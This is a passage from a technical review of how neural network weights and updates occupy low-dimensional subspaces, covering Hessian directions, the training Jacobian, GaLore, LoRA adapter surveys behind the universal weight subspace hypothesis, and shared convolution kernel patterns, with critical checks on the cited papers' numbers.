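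The theory differs from real networks in two ways. It assumes a quadratic loss, whose Hessian is the same everywhere, and its alignment results assume that the number of steep directions grows in proportion to the number of weights. The digit classifier has about ten steep directions out of 89,610. The paper's own experiments simulate the quadratic loss, with 50 steep directions out of 500.

### Larger models and distributed training

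If most of the progress in training comes from movement outside the top Hessian subspace, increasing that movement should speed up training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BSFA* on a two-layer transformer by multiplying the parts of each update inside and outside the subspace by separate factors. Changing the factor for the inside part from 0.1 to 3 barely affected the speed of training, but larger values caused sudden spikes in the loss. Tripling only the outside part made training considerably faster, whereas tripling the whole update made it diverge.

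In language models of 72 and 134 million weights, the method trained about twice as fast as AdamW, a standard version of Adam. Computing Hessian eigenvectors repeatedly would have been too slow at this size, so the method estimated the steep directions by principal component analysis of recent updates, separately for each block of weights. This analysis can find the steep directions because movement along them swings back and forth, so it varies most from step to step. The speed-up fits the valley picture, but it is less direct evidence than a test with the exact subspace.

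In the distributed training setup of *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026), four machines, called workers, start from the same weights, take five SGD steps each on different data, and then average their weights. The projection test gave the same result on these averaged updates as on updates from a single machine. Training stalled or diverged when the updates were confined to the top Hessian subspace, and was as fast as normal training or slightly faster when that subspace was removed from them.

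The differences between the workers also turned out to reveal the steep directions. Gradient components that all workers share cancel when one subtracts the average, so what remains comes from noise. For M workers that take τ steps, the variance of one worker's deviation from the average along a Hessian eigenvector is approximately

η²(1 − 1/M)σ²[1 + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)^(2(τ−1))],

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. At moderate step sizes, the sum in brackets is smaller for larger λ, because steep walls pull the workers back together. The deviations concentrate in steep directions only if the noise there is much stronger. Earlier measurements support this, with noise variance growing roughly as a power of λ between 1 and 2. Dimlioglu and colleagues collected deviations from recent rounds and found that the subspace they span captures a large part of the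 gradient's component in the top Hessian subspace. The capture was best for the transformer, which had only two top directions to find.

### Gradient subspaces that change with the sample

A related question is whether the gradient of a single weight matrix has a stable subspace. GaLore, a memory-saving method for training language models, relies on one. For each matrix, it finds the r strongest singular directions of the current gradient and runs Adam only in those directions. It recomputes the directions at regular intervals. The saving is large because Adam otherwise has to store two running averages for every weight. In *No Subspace to Track* (2026), Thomas measured how far the subspace turns between one such refresh and the next. If θ₁ to θ_r are the principal angles between the old and new subspaces, the distance is

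√(2r − 2(cos θ₁ + … + cos θ_r)).

The distance between two r-dimensional subspaces is 0 if they are identical and √(2r) if they are orthogonal. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, Thomas reports distances of 96.7 to 99.6 per cent of the maximum at every refresh, for values of r from 32 to 256.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the formula. Pythia-1B has a width of 2,048 and inner MLP layers of width 8,192. In spaces of those sizes, two random 256-dimensional subspaces are only about 83 to 92 per cent of the maximum distance apart, because they overlap somewhat by chance. The reported figure for r = 256 is 98 per cent, so the subspaces would have to overlap less than random ones do. Thomas may have compared the singular vectors one by one after matching their signs, which would also count rotations within an unchanged subspace as movement. The figures show that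 the individual directions change almost completely, but they probably exaggerate how far the subspace moves.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that nearly all the apparent turning comes from the choice of examples. Thomas took one checkpoint of a model with 160 million weights, split a batch of text into two halves, and used the same weights to compute the top 128 directions from each half. The distance between the two subspaces was 72.5 per cent of the maximum, compared with 74.2 per cent for subspaces a full refresh interval apart and about 80 per cent for random subspaces of that size. On average, only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible from one half to the other.

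The reason is that neighbouring singular values around the 128th differ by only about 0.5 per cent, so very little noise can mix their directions. For example, suppose a two-by-two diagonal matrix has entries 1.005 and 1, and noise adds 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector turns by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same noise would turn it by 0.3 degrees.

The same effect may explain why Gur-Ari and colleagues found a stable top Hessian subspace but no stability in the next ten directions, since only the top eigenvalues are well separated from the rest. A small subspace is identifiable only where such a gap exists. Thomas found no gap near the 128th direction in any of ten language models with up to 8 billion weights, and the disagreement between two samples was 67 to 83 per cent of the maximum. In the Pythia family, the number of reproducible directions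 fell from about 50 in the smallest model to 21 in the largest. More examples helped only slowly, because the weaker directions contain real signal as well as noise.

GaLore works despite this because the reproducible core carries much of the gradient and the weaker directions are nearly interchangeable, so almost any selection of them captures a similar share. In Pythia-1B, the 128 directions captured 67 to 73 per cent of the gradient's squared length throughout training, although the directions kept changing.

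### How a change to the initial weights survives training

Gradients describe one step at a time. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, treat the whole of training as a function f that turns initial weights θ₀ into final weights f(θ₀). With the data order fixed, a small change δ to the initial weights changes the final weights by approximately Jδ:

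f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jδ.

The entry in row i and column j of the training Jacobian J is the rate at which the final value of weight i changes with the initial value of weight j. The singular value decomposition of J gives a set of initial directions vᵢ, final directions uᵢ and singular values σᵢ. A small change of size s in the initial weights along vᵢ becomes a change of size σᵢs in the final weights along uᵢ. Training erases the change if σᵢ is 0 and magnifies it if σᵢ is above 1. If σᵢ is 1 and uᵢ equals vᵢ, training leaves the change intact.

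For a quadratic loss ½θᵀHθ and very small steps, J has an exact formula. The weights follow dθ/dt = −Hθ, so after time t they are

θ(t) = exp(−Ht)θ₀,

and J is exp(−Ht). Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the singular value is e^(−λt). Add to the valley a third weight z that has no effect on the loss, and train until t = 1, which takes 10,000 steps of size 0.0001. The factor is practically 0 for x, 0.37 for y and exactly 1 for z. A direction with curvature −1, where the loss bends downwards, would have a factor of 2.7. Such directions do not occur in a bowl or a valley, but they do occur in neural networks.

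Belrose and Scherlis computed J for a network small enough to differentiate through all of training. It had 64 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with 4,810 weights and biases in total. They trained it to classify 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits for 25 passes through the data, until the training loss was close to zero. About 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to 1, and the corresponding initial and final directions were nearly identical, so training left changes along these directions nearly unchanged. It magnified changes along about 500 other directions, in some cases by orders of magnitude, and reduced them along about 750. The counts are approximate because the boundaries between the groups are gradual.

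Belrose and Scherlis call the unchanged directions "the bulk", but Song and colleagues use the same word for everything outside the top Hessian subspace. In the valley with three weights, the bulk would be z alone by the first definition, and y and z together by the second. In the 4,810-weight network, it would have about 3,000 dimensions by the first definition and 4,800 by the second. Song and colleagues' finding that learning happens in the bulk is therefore compatible with Belrose and Scherlis's finding that training does almost nothing in their smaller bulk.

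J is derived from an infinitesimal change, so it may not predict the effect of a large one. Belrose and Scherlis tested this by retraining the network from initial weights altered by amounts from 0.001 to 1,000. Along a typical unchanged direction, the prediction held over the whole range, with almost no side effects in other directions. The prediction failed for changes between 0.1 and 1 along the most strongly magnified direction.

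Two runs that start from different random weights keep almost all of their initial differences along the unchanged directions. The final weights of small networks like this one therefore can't all lie in one small subspace, even if the changes from training do. Weight decay would gradually erase the initial differences.

### What the unchanged directions do

Belrose and Scherlis next shifted the final weights by a distance of 1 along one singular direction at a time and measured how much the network's predictions changed. On new digits from the same source, shifts along the directions that training had left unchanged had almost no effect, while shifts along the others had a noticeable effect. But on images of random noise, shifts along the unchanged directions had about as much effect as any others, and on digits with inverted colours their effect was no longer dramatically weaker.

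For example, suppose a pixel is blank in every training image. The gradient for each first-layer weight attached to it is always zero, because every term in that gradient is multiplied by the pixel's value. These weights therefore keep their random initial values and have no effect on ordinary digits. Inverting the colours turns the pixel fully on, so its 64 untrained weights affect the output. The same reasoning applies to any fixed combination of pixels that is always zero in the data, and approximately to combinations that hardly vary.

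A separate measurement also links the unchanged directions to the data, and shows that part of the unchanged subspace can be identified before training. Belrose and Scherlis calculated how sensitive an untrained network's predictions were to each direction in weight space. For the digits, about 600 directions had almost no influence on the predictions, and the least influential directions overlapped strongly with the unchanged ones. For noise images, the overlap was no greater than chance.

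### Overlap between runs

The unchanged directions of two networks overlapped much more than random subspaces of the same size, both when the networks had different random initial weights and when they had the same initial weights but one learned from randomly shuffled labels. Belrose and Scherlis measured overlap by the mean cosine of the principal angles, and the result held wherever they set the cutoff for counting a direction as unchanged. However, chance overlap is high for such large subspaces. Any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space share at least 1,190 dimensions, and random ones have a mean cosine of about 0.72, so even perfect agreement would score only about 0.28 above chance.

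If the unchanged subspaces of two runs overlap more than expected by chance, so do the subspaces at right angles to them, which contain the directions that training affects. This is evidence that independent runs change their weights in partly the same region. The region still has about 1,800 dimensions, more than a third of the whole space, so it is much larger than a subspace of a few dozen directions.

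The comparison did not match the neurons of the two networks, and this omission would normally hide any agreement. The blank pixel may explain why some agreement remains visible. Reordering the hidden neurons shuffles the pixel's 64 weights, but the 64-dimensional subspace they span stays the same. Agreement that comes from the inputs in this way does not show whether the two networks have the same neurons.

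As a control, Belrose and Scherlis trained the network on random noise images instead of digits, and very few singular values were close to 1. In noise, every pixel varies independently, so no combination of pixels stays blank. Together with the shuffled-label result, this suggests that the unchanged directions come mainly from the structure of the inputs and depend little on what the network has to learn about them.

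### Training inside each region

In the final experiment, Belrose and Scherlis confined training to directions chosen from J, much as Li and colleagues confined it to random ones. The network learned with about 300 of the directions that training damps most, or about 1,000 of those it magnifies most. With the directions whose singular values were closest to 1, it needed about 4,000 of the 4,810, and these included many from outside the unchanged group. Training with the unchanged directions removed worked essentially as well as normal training.

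Learning in the 300 damped directions may not make them special, because a few hundred random directions are enough to learn handwritten digits in some networks. The failure to learn in the 3,000 unchanged directions is more informative. A random subspace of 3,000 dimensions would capture on average 62 per cent of the squared length of any weight change, which should leave ample room for learning, so the failure shows that the unchanged directions differ from random ones. All runs used the same settings as ordinary training, and Belrose and Scherlis note that longer training might improve the restricted runs.

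### What the small networks limit

The training Jacobian has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so it is very hard to compute for larger networks. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Belrose and Scherlis also studied LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, whose Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries. Most of its singular values were again very close to 1. Computing them took hundreds of days of processor time, and computing the corresponding directions was infeasible. It is therefore unknown whether those directions would overlap between runs or whether moving the weights along them would leave predictions unchanged.

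The share of unchanged directions may also be very different in a language model. Small images of digits have blank borders and strongly related neighbouring pixels, so many combinations of inputs vary little or not at all. Text varies much more, and language models are usually trained with weight decay. Neither network that Belrose and Scherlis studied was a transformer.

The Hessian results extend to larger networks, but the tests that confine training to the top Hessian subspace were also run on small ones, mostly with only a few thousand examples. Zhou and colleagues computed Hessian eigenvectors directly for two larger image networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, but only rescaled the two parts of each update, which made training about four times as fast. The usual definition of the top Hessian subspace also depends on the number of classes. A language model has tens of thousands of classes,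 one for each token, but Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that only the largest few tens of eigenvalues stand out. For such models, researchers have to choose the size of the subspace from the eigenvalues. If these fall off smoothly, as the singular values of the gradients do in Thomas's measurements, there may be no clear cutoff.

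## Surveys of models fine-tuned from one base

Finished models are much easier to obtain than records of their training. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts many fine-tuned copies of a few popular networks. Researchers can search these for shared weight subspaces even when the networks' size makes computing a training Jacobian infeasible. Kaushik and colleagues did so with more than 1,200 models. Their universal weight subspace hypothesis, published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, is that networks of one architecture "systematically converge to shared spectral subspaces regardless of initialization, task, or domain".

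Most of their models are fine-tunes. The collections include 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers (which process an image as a grid of patches), 50 LLaMA-3 language models with 8 billion weights each, 177 GPT-2 models and eight Flan-T5 models. They also analysed some smaller sets of networks trained from scratch.

### How the survey finds directions

The procedure treats each layer separately. Take the factor A of the adapters for one Mistral weight matrix. Each adapter has rank 16, so its A has 16 rows, and each row has 4,096 entries. Kaushik and colleagues stack the rows from all 500 adapters, which gives 8,000 vectors, and subtract the average row μ. They then compute the principal components and keep the first k as the columns of a matrix V. To rebuild an adapter, they replace each of its rows x with

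x̂ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ).

They apply the same method to the columns of B and to the rows or columns of full weight matrices. Their general algorithm, a higher-order version of the singular value decomposition, can compress several axes of the stacked weights at once. When it compresses only one axis, it is ordinary principal component analysis.

A direction in this survey is therefore a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each input or output of a layer, rather than a direction in the space of all the network's weights. Two adapters can share all 16 directions and still do different things, because each row of a factor combines the directions with its own 16 coefficients. Given the directions, a factor with 16 rows is specified by 256 coefficients instead of 65,536 numbers.

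Kaushik and colleagues found that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the variance in each layer of the Mistral adapters. Chance cannot explain this, because the top 16 components of 8,000 random vectors of this length would hold only about 1 per cent of the variance.

The spectrum of the LLaMA models is harder to interpret. Kaushik and colleagues point out that most of its eigenvalues are below 0.001. If an eigenvalue here means a component's share of the variance, this is weak evidence of low-dimensional structure, because 4,096 equally important directions would each have a share of only 0.00024. Kaushik and colleagues also suggest discarding every component with a share below 0.01, but a thousand components with a share of 0.0005 each would together hold half the variance. Whether the discarded components matter has to be judged by how well the rebuilt models perform.

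### Rebuilding models from shared directions

The Mistral adapters come from 500 tasks in one large benchmark of written instructions. Kaushik and colleagues tested the rebuilt adapters with Rouge-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer. On nine tasks left out when computing the directions, the original adapters scored 73.7. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 with directions from 50 other adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450.

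A few hundred tasks seem to supply nearly all the directions that a new task from the same benchmark needs, but 50 are far too few. The comparison does not include a score for Mistral without an adapter, so it is unclear how much of each adapter's benefit remained.

Sixteen directions were probably also too few to produce these scores. Kaushik and colleagues report a 19-fold saving in memory, counting the shared directions once and the coefficients for every adapter. Counted this way, 16 directions would give a saving of about 170-fold for factors with 4,096 entries per row. A 19-fold saving corresponds to more than 100 directions, so the rebuilt adapters probably used many more than 16, though still a small fraction of 4,096.

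As a control, they rebuilt adapters from leftover directions, the strongest components after the first k. These adapters performed drastically worse, which shows that the leading directions carry more of what the adapters learned than the next ones do. But principal component analysis sorts directions by variance, so the leftover ones retain less of each adapter by construction, and performance should drop whether or not the leading directions are universal.

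The control also differs from the random-subspace experiments of Li and colleagues, in which training could find a new solution within the chosen directions. Projection only keeps the part of an existing solution that lies in those directions. A closer comparison would train new coefficients in the leftover directions, or in random ones, and test whether the model still learned the task.

Adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, gave a similar result with 16 directions. For ten artistic styles, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt each adapter using directions from the other adapters. The average CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text description, was 19.83 for the rebuilt adapters and 19.73 for the originals. A score for the generator without an adapter would help interpret these results too, since an image can match its description without reproducing the style.

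For vision transformers, they projected whole weight matrices onto 16 directions, leaving out the first and last layers, whose shapes depend on the task. Rebuilt models from the collection classified 94.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 94.4 per cent for the originals. For models left out of the collection, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent, so errors rose by about 40 per cent. Each comparison used only four or five models.

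The shared-subspace method did worse on eight adapters for another vision transformer, though Kaushik and colleagues present this result as a success. It kept 83.5 per cent of the original accuracy on average, against 68.0 per cent for the best of the model-merging methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that their method keeps separate coefficients for each task and uses the right ones at test time, so it solves an easier problem than the merging methods, which produce a single set of weights for all eight tasks.

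The losses are considerable even on that easier problem. The adapter for traffic signs kept only 61 per cent of its accuracy, falling from 92.7 to about 57 per cent, and the one for satellite images kept 66 per cent. All eight adapters had contributed to the shared directions, so the subspace was evidently too small for some of the tasks used to build it.

### Training only the coefficients

If the directions are reusable, a new task should require only new coefficients. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on five image datasets, using directions from models that had not seen the data:

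| Dataset | Full training (86 million weights) | Coefficients only (10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Food-101 | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 98.8% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Pets | 91.2% | 89.4% |

Four of the losses are between 1.6 and 2.7 points. On Flowers, a set of flower photographs in about a hundred categories, the loss is 8.7 points, which raises the error rate about eightfold, from 1.2 to 9.9 per cent. This is a small-scale test of reuse, because the subspace had only four dimensions per layer and came from four or five models rather than from the collection of 500.

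The 10,000 coefficients probably describe an adapter on top of a frozen pretrained network, since Kaushik and colleagues refer to the source models in this experiment as LoRAs. They do not replace the 86 million weights. They would also be too few to describe the full network. With four directions, describing a 768 by 768 matrix row by row takes 3,072 coefficients, so 10,000 would cover only three of the dozens of such matrices in this transformer. The count must also exclude the final layer, because mapping 768 features to 100 classes takes 76,800 weights by itself.

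Much of the accuracy may therefore come from the pretrained network. Two useful baselines would be to train only a new final layer on the frozen network, and to replace the shared directions with random ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues had already fine-tuned a pretrained language model to 90 per cent of full performance using a few hundred random directions, and all five results in the table, including Flowers, are above 90 per cent of full training. Without these baselines, the experiment shows that the shared directions are adequate, but not that they are better than others.

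A test on language tasks also lacks a comparison with random directions. Kaushik and colleagues used six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and took the directions for each task from adapters trained on the other five. Training the coefficients gave an average score of 84.0, slightly above the 83.7 of ordinary LoRA, and one version trained twice as fast. They followed the test setup of VeRA, a method that trains small vectors between frozen random matrices, but did not list its scores, which would have provided the missing comparison.

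### The shared-start objection

Readers of the first version objected that most of these models are fine-tunes of the same few networks. Models that start from the same weights and train briefly will stay close together, so any similarity between them is unsurprising. On this view, the survey's findings are properties of particular pretrained models that were mistaken for properties of an architecture.

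The paper's model lists support the objection. The caption for the vision transformers describes them as "Finetuned Models" and names one standard network, ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. The entries have names such as "finetuned-indian-food" and "vit-base-beans". Some differ only in one training setting, such as learning rate or weight decay, and others are repeated runs on different splits of one dataset. Yet Kaushik and colleagues state on their project page that the shared structure appears in these models "despite random initializations".

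The other lists are similar. Kaushik and colleagues describe the LLaMA models as fine-tuned, and all 500 Mistral adapters belong to the same instruction-tuned Mistral model. More than half of the listed GPT-2 models come from one project on one Hugging Face account, with names that refer to software projects such as Moodle and Mesos. A few of the remaining GPT-2 models, for languages other than English, may have started from different weights. The "unseen" vision transformers are new to the calculation, but they come from the same list of fine-tunes and share the same base model. These collections cannot support the claim that subspaces agree regardless of initialization.

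When full weight matrices are compared, the base weights they share can be enough to make them appear low-dimensional. Suppose a base matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Fine-tuning on one task changes them to (3, 0.1) and (−3, −0.1), and fine-tuning on another changes them to (3, −0.1) and (−3, 0.1). The average of these four rows is zero, and the first axis holds 99.9 per cent of the variance. But the two models do not differ along this axis, and projecting their rows onto it gives the base matrix in both cases.

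The survey subtracts an average row, which leaves a copy of the base matrix in the data for every model, and the structure of that matrix then dominates the spectrum. One could instead subtract the pretrained weights first and analyse only the changes. For the accuracy tests, one could put the pretrained weights back into the middle layers of each fine-tuned model and measure how far accuracy falls. If it falls only a little, the rebuilt models' accuracy mainly shows that the base is a good network.

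The storage savings can be read the same way. The eight Flan-T5 models are fine-tunes of one network. The subspace that keeps 90 per cent of their variance reduces the storage for their matrices by 85 per cent, and storing one copy instead of eight would save 87.5 per cent.

The objection is less effective against the adapters, because these contain only the change to the base weights. Models close to a base need not lie in a small subspace, since 500 points can be within a tiny distance of the base and still spread out in 500 different directions. Kaushik and colleagues give a similar reason for studying adapters, citing evidence that LoRA updates are only weakly aligned with the pretrained weights. Their fuller reply is the set of networks trained from scratch, which the October 2026 version expands. They say that separating the causes would take controlled experiments, which they leave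 to future work.

A common base can still shape the weight changes. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix, every row of the gradient is a combination of the inputs, as in the formula W₂ᵀEXᵀ for linear networks. The same frozen network produces the initial inputs for all 500 Mistral adapters. If those inputs vary mostly along a few directions, the gradients for very different tasks will lie mostly along the same few. These shared directions would be real and useful for compressing adapters, but they would be specific to that copy of Mistral. A separately pretrained copy could have a rotated residual stream, in which case the directions would not carry over.

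### Stored factors and the random start of A

Kaushik and colleagues caution that the factors of an adapter's update are not unique, so an analysis of the stored A and B describes one arbitrary way of writing the update. The choice of factors can completely change the result. If two rank-one adapters are both stored as (b, a), their B factors show no variance after centring. Flipping both signs in one adapter puts all the variance along b, although its update stays the same. Scaling B up and A down by the same factor would also give an adapter more influence on the components of B without changing its update.

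Ordinary training does not pick among these pairs at random, so the stored factors may still have regular structure. Kaushik and colleagues claim no more than this, and they suggest analysing the products BA as a remedy.

Sharing a random seed across adapters could cause a related and more serious problem. Unlike B, A starts with random values, and people often train many adapters with the same seed. If all 500 Mistral adapters began with the same A and training moved it only a little, the 8,000 stacked rows would be 16 random vectors repeated 500 times with small variations. After centring, 16 vectors span at most 15 dimensions, so the analysis would find nearly all the variance of A in 15 or fewer directions, whatever the tasks were.

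That is close to the result Kaushik and colleagues report. With different seeds and equally little movement, the top 16 directions would hold about 1 per cent. The survey alone can't show which case applies, because it refers to Brüel-Gabrielsson and co-authors, who created the adapters, for the training details. Analysing only B would help, since B does not start from random values. The scores for unseen tasks suggest that B has learned structure that takes many tasks to find. If the adapters shared their starting A, 50 of them would be enough to identify its directions, so the improvement from 50 to 450 adapters would have to come mainly from what the adapters learned.

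Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, measured how much the random seed matters. They trained rank-32 adapters for the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on solutions to mathematics problems. They compared the products BA because different factors B and A can give the same product. Two runs with the same method but different seeds produced updates with a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at a rate a hundred times higher.

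The disagreement was almost entirely on the input side. At the low rate, the strongest output directions of the two updates had a cosine of 0.99, while the strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.07. The first training step explains why. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix and A₀ is the random start, the gradient for B is GA₀ᵀ. A step of size η from B = 0 therefore gives the update

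BA₀ = −ηGA₀ᵀA₀.

The columns of the first weight update are combinations of the columns of G, which depend on the data and the base model, while its rows are combinations of the random rows of A₀. A does not change in this step, because its gradient is BᵀG and B is still zero. At higher learning rates, A can turn further towards useful inputs, which fits the rise in the cosine to 0.36.

The two updates had different directions, but averaging them raised the loss by only 0.004. Low overlap between two adapters therefore does not mean that they learned different things. When adapters share a seed, high overlap is also weak evidence that their tasks led them to the same directions. The agreement across seeds on the output side is real, however, at least for models that share a base and training data.

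### Updates from different training objectives

Nikolich and colleagues tested whether a shared base is enough to determine the directions of fine-tuning by training adapters with six different objectives, each starting from the same random A. A stronger model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, and a program checked the answers. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest objective, trains on every solution. RFT trains only on the correct ones, and RIFT weights the solutions by whether they are correct. DFT multiplies the loss for each token by the probability the model currently gives that token. Offline GRPO applies GRPO's comparison within each group to these fixed solutions. DPO trains on pairs of solutions, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

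They measured the cosine between whole updates and the principal angles between the ten strongest output directions for each matrix. The angles in the table are medians over 144 matrices:

| Compared with supervised fine-tuning | Cosine | Smallest angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.98 | 7° | 36° |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 8° | 40° |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 19° | 76° |
| DFT | 0.57 | 27° | 85° |
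| DPO | 0.06 | 55° | 90° |

Removing the wrong solutions or giving them less weight hardly changed the direction of the update. Multiplying by the token probabilities, as DFT does, changed it far more, although DFT uses no information about which solutions are correct. The offline GRPO update kept a large component along the supervised direction, but about two thirds of its length was perpendicular to that direction, and the perpendicular share was higher in the last layers. The pattern was similar in a second model, Llama-3.2-3B.

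Nikolich and colleagues describe DPO's subspace as nearly orthogonal to the supervised one. This is fair for the update as a whole, but their claim that the matrices are orthogonal "at every singular index" is too strong. They base it on the largest of the ten angles, which is also 85 degrees for DFT. The smallest angle for DPO is 55 degrees, compared with around 80 for two random ten-dimensional subspaces in matrices of these sizes, so some output directions overlap well beyond chance.

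DPO also used a tenth of the learning rate and less data, about 1,800 pairs of solutions compared with about 75,000 single solutions for the other methods. A tenfold change in the learning rate rotates a supervised update to a cosine of about 0.55 with the original, so the learning rate alone is unlikely to bring the cosine down to 0.06. The smaller dataset could account for part of the difference.

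Nikolich and colleagues also trained an online version of GRPO, in which the model writes its own solutions during training. Its update had a cosine of 0.025 with the supervised fine-tuning update, compared with 0.74 for offline GRPO. The update from DAPO, another online method, was also nearly perpendicular to the supervised one, and its cosine with the online GRPO update was −0.16. Much of the agreement among the offline methods apparently came from imitating the same fixed set of texts.

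The directions also differed in their effect on performance. Before this training, the model solved 94.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 87.6 per cent, while DPO and online GRPO left it at 94.2 and 93.7 per cent. DPO thus did better than the supervised methods mostly because they made the model worse. DPO's update was also about 13 times smaller than the supervised one, and online GRPO's was about 10 times smaller.

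Nearly perpendicular updates do not by themselves contradict the universal subspace hypothesis, because a 16-dimensional subspace can contain 16 mutually perpendicular directions. A decisive test would measure how much of a DPO update remains after projection onto directions from a large collection of supervised adapters. The Mistral collection cannot be used for this test because all its adapters come from one benchmark. At least three of the LLaMA models have "DPO" in their names, but the shared base would hide the difference between DPO and supervised updates in full weight matrices. For now, the adapters support a narrower claim than the hypothesis, namely that similar kinds of training on related tasks use many of the same output directions when they start from one pretrained model.

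## Surveys of models trained from scratch

Similarities between networks trained from scratch cannot be explained by a shared starting point, but the networks' neurons are generally in different orders. Some researchers therefore compare only properties that mean the same thing in every network, such as positions in an image, singular values or predictions. Others first fit a rotation that aligns one network's activations with another's.

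### Nine image networks rebuilt from one another's kernels

Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine copies of ResNet-50, an image network, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. The datasets include everyday photographs, medical scans, faces and house numbers. A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for every pair of an input channel and an output channel. For each of 52 layers, Kaushik and colleagues wrote each k by k kernel as a list of k² numbers, stacked the kernels from several models, and computed principal components as in their survey of fine-tuned models.

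To test a model, they computed the components from the other eight and projected the model's kernels onto them, with no further training. They also ran the test with the model included. The original networks averaged 81.00 per cent on five tasks, and the rebuilt ones scored as follows:

| Variance kept | Accuracy, model left out | Accuracy, model included | Coefficients per model |
|---|---|---|---|
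| 60% | 56.69% | 62.71% | 1.28 million |
| 70% | 69.97% | 71.56% | 1.64 million |
| 80% | 77.91% | 78.26% | 2.10 million |
| 90% | 80.41% | 80.45% | not reported |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% | not reported |

At 80 per cent and above, leaving the model out makes the result barely worse. The kernels of a new network lie close to directions found in other networks, even though the networks started from different weights and were trained on different data.

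A 3 by 3 kernel has only nine dimensions, however, and keeping all nine reproduces every kernel exactly in any basis. Accuracy must therefore return to 81.00 per cent as the variance kept approaches 100 per cent, so the upper rows of the table are the informative ones. A standard ResNet-50 has 1,257,472 3 by 3 kernels, so 1.28 million coefficients is about one per kernel and 2.10 million is about 1.7. Trained kernels are clearly more regular than kernels with independent random entries, which would need six directions to keep 60 per cent of the variance and eight to keep 80 per cent.

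A 1 by 1 kernel is a single number, so projection can't reduce it further. ResNet-50 has about 12.1 million of these kernels, more than half of its 23.5 million convolutional weights, and the coefficient counts evidently leave them out. Including them, each network rebuilt at 80 per cent of the variance would still need about 14 million numbers specific to that network.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained the coefficients of the left-out models, along with their final layers, on three of the tasks. With a subspace that kept 80 per cent of the variance, this raised mean accuracy from 87.06 to 88.87 per cent, compared with 90.59 per cent for the original models. The training appears to start from the projected weights of a network that had already learned the task, so the result shows how well training can recover the accuracy lost in projection, not how well a new task can be learned in the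 subspace.

They regard the results as a lower bound because this collection of models scores very low, at 0.018, on their own measure of suitability. More models may not help much, since eight models already provide about 2.1 million kernels from a single layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, which is plenty for estimating directions in nine dimensions.

### What the kernel basis ignores

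Let w_oi be the kernel from input channel i to output channel o, written as a list of k² numbers, and let μ be the average kernel. The principal components are the eigenvectors of

S = (1/N) Σ (w_oi − μ)(w_oi − μ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all N pairs of channels. Reordering the channels only reorders the terms of the sum, so S and its eigenvectors stay the same. The axes of S are positions such as "top left", which have the same meaning in every network. No alignment is necessary.

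Reordering the channels is not the only change that leaves the basis the same. Suppose two output channels have kernels p and q for the same input channel. Rotating the two channels by 45 degrees gives the kernels (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, and their outer products still add up to ppᵀ + qqᵀ. Any rotation of the channels leaves S unchanged, apart from its effect on the average kernel. Two networks whose channels detect entirely different things can therefore have the same basis of spatial patterns, with each network using its own coefficients to combine channels.

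It is also unclear whether the patterns need to come from trained networks. For the ResNets, Kaushik and colleagues do not report projecting the kernels onto random directions, or onto generic smooth patterns such as a uniform patch and a gradual change from left to right. Their control with leftover directions used LoRA adapters. If the generic patterns preserved accuracy equally well, the ResNet experiment would show only that trained kernels are smooth.

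Another experiment suggests that ResNet-50 does not need the shared patterns. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all spatial kernels at their random initial values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and three other networks lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while networks without 1 by 1 layers after the spatial ones lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with such layers lost 3 to 8 points, while ResNet-18, which lacks them, lost 35.

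The 1 by 1 layers help because they compute weighted sums of channels, and a weighted sum of convolutions is a convolution with the weighted sum of the kernels. Enough random kernels can produce any kernel this way, although in practice the steps between the layers make the result approximate. The frozen kernels span all nine dimensions, so the experiment can't serve as the missing control for a basis of one or two directions.

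### Kernel patterns that recur

The patterns recur widely. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, had earlier collected 1.46 billion 3 by 3 kernels from 647 public models, covering 11 kinds of task and 71 datasets. They grouped the kernels by task, type of image and other properties, and computed principal components for each group. The components often looked similar across groups, with a few exceptions, such as networks trained to tell generated images from real ones. The variance along each component differed considerably between groups. When they retrained small networks with new random seeds, most had nearly the same distribution of coefficients each time.

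In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained versions of VGG-11, an image network with eight convolutional layers, using kernels of size 3, 5 and 7. From the second layer onward, the leading eigenvectors of the kernel covariance formed much the same set at every depth, for every kernel size and across three datasets. Layers differed mainly in the variance along each eigenvector.

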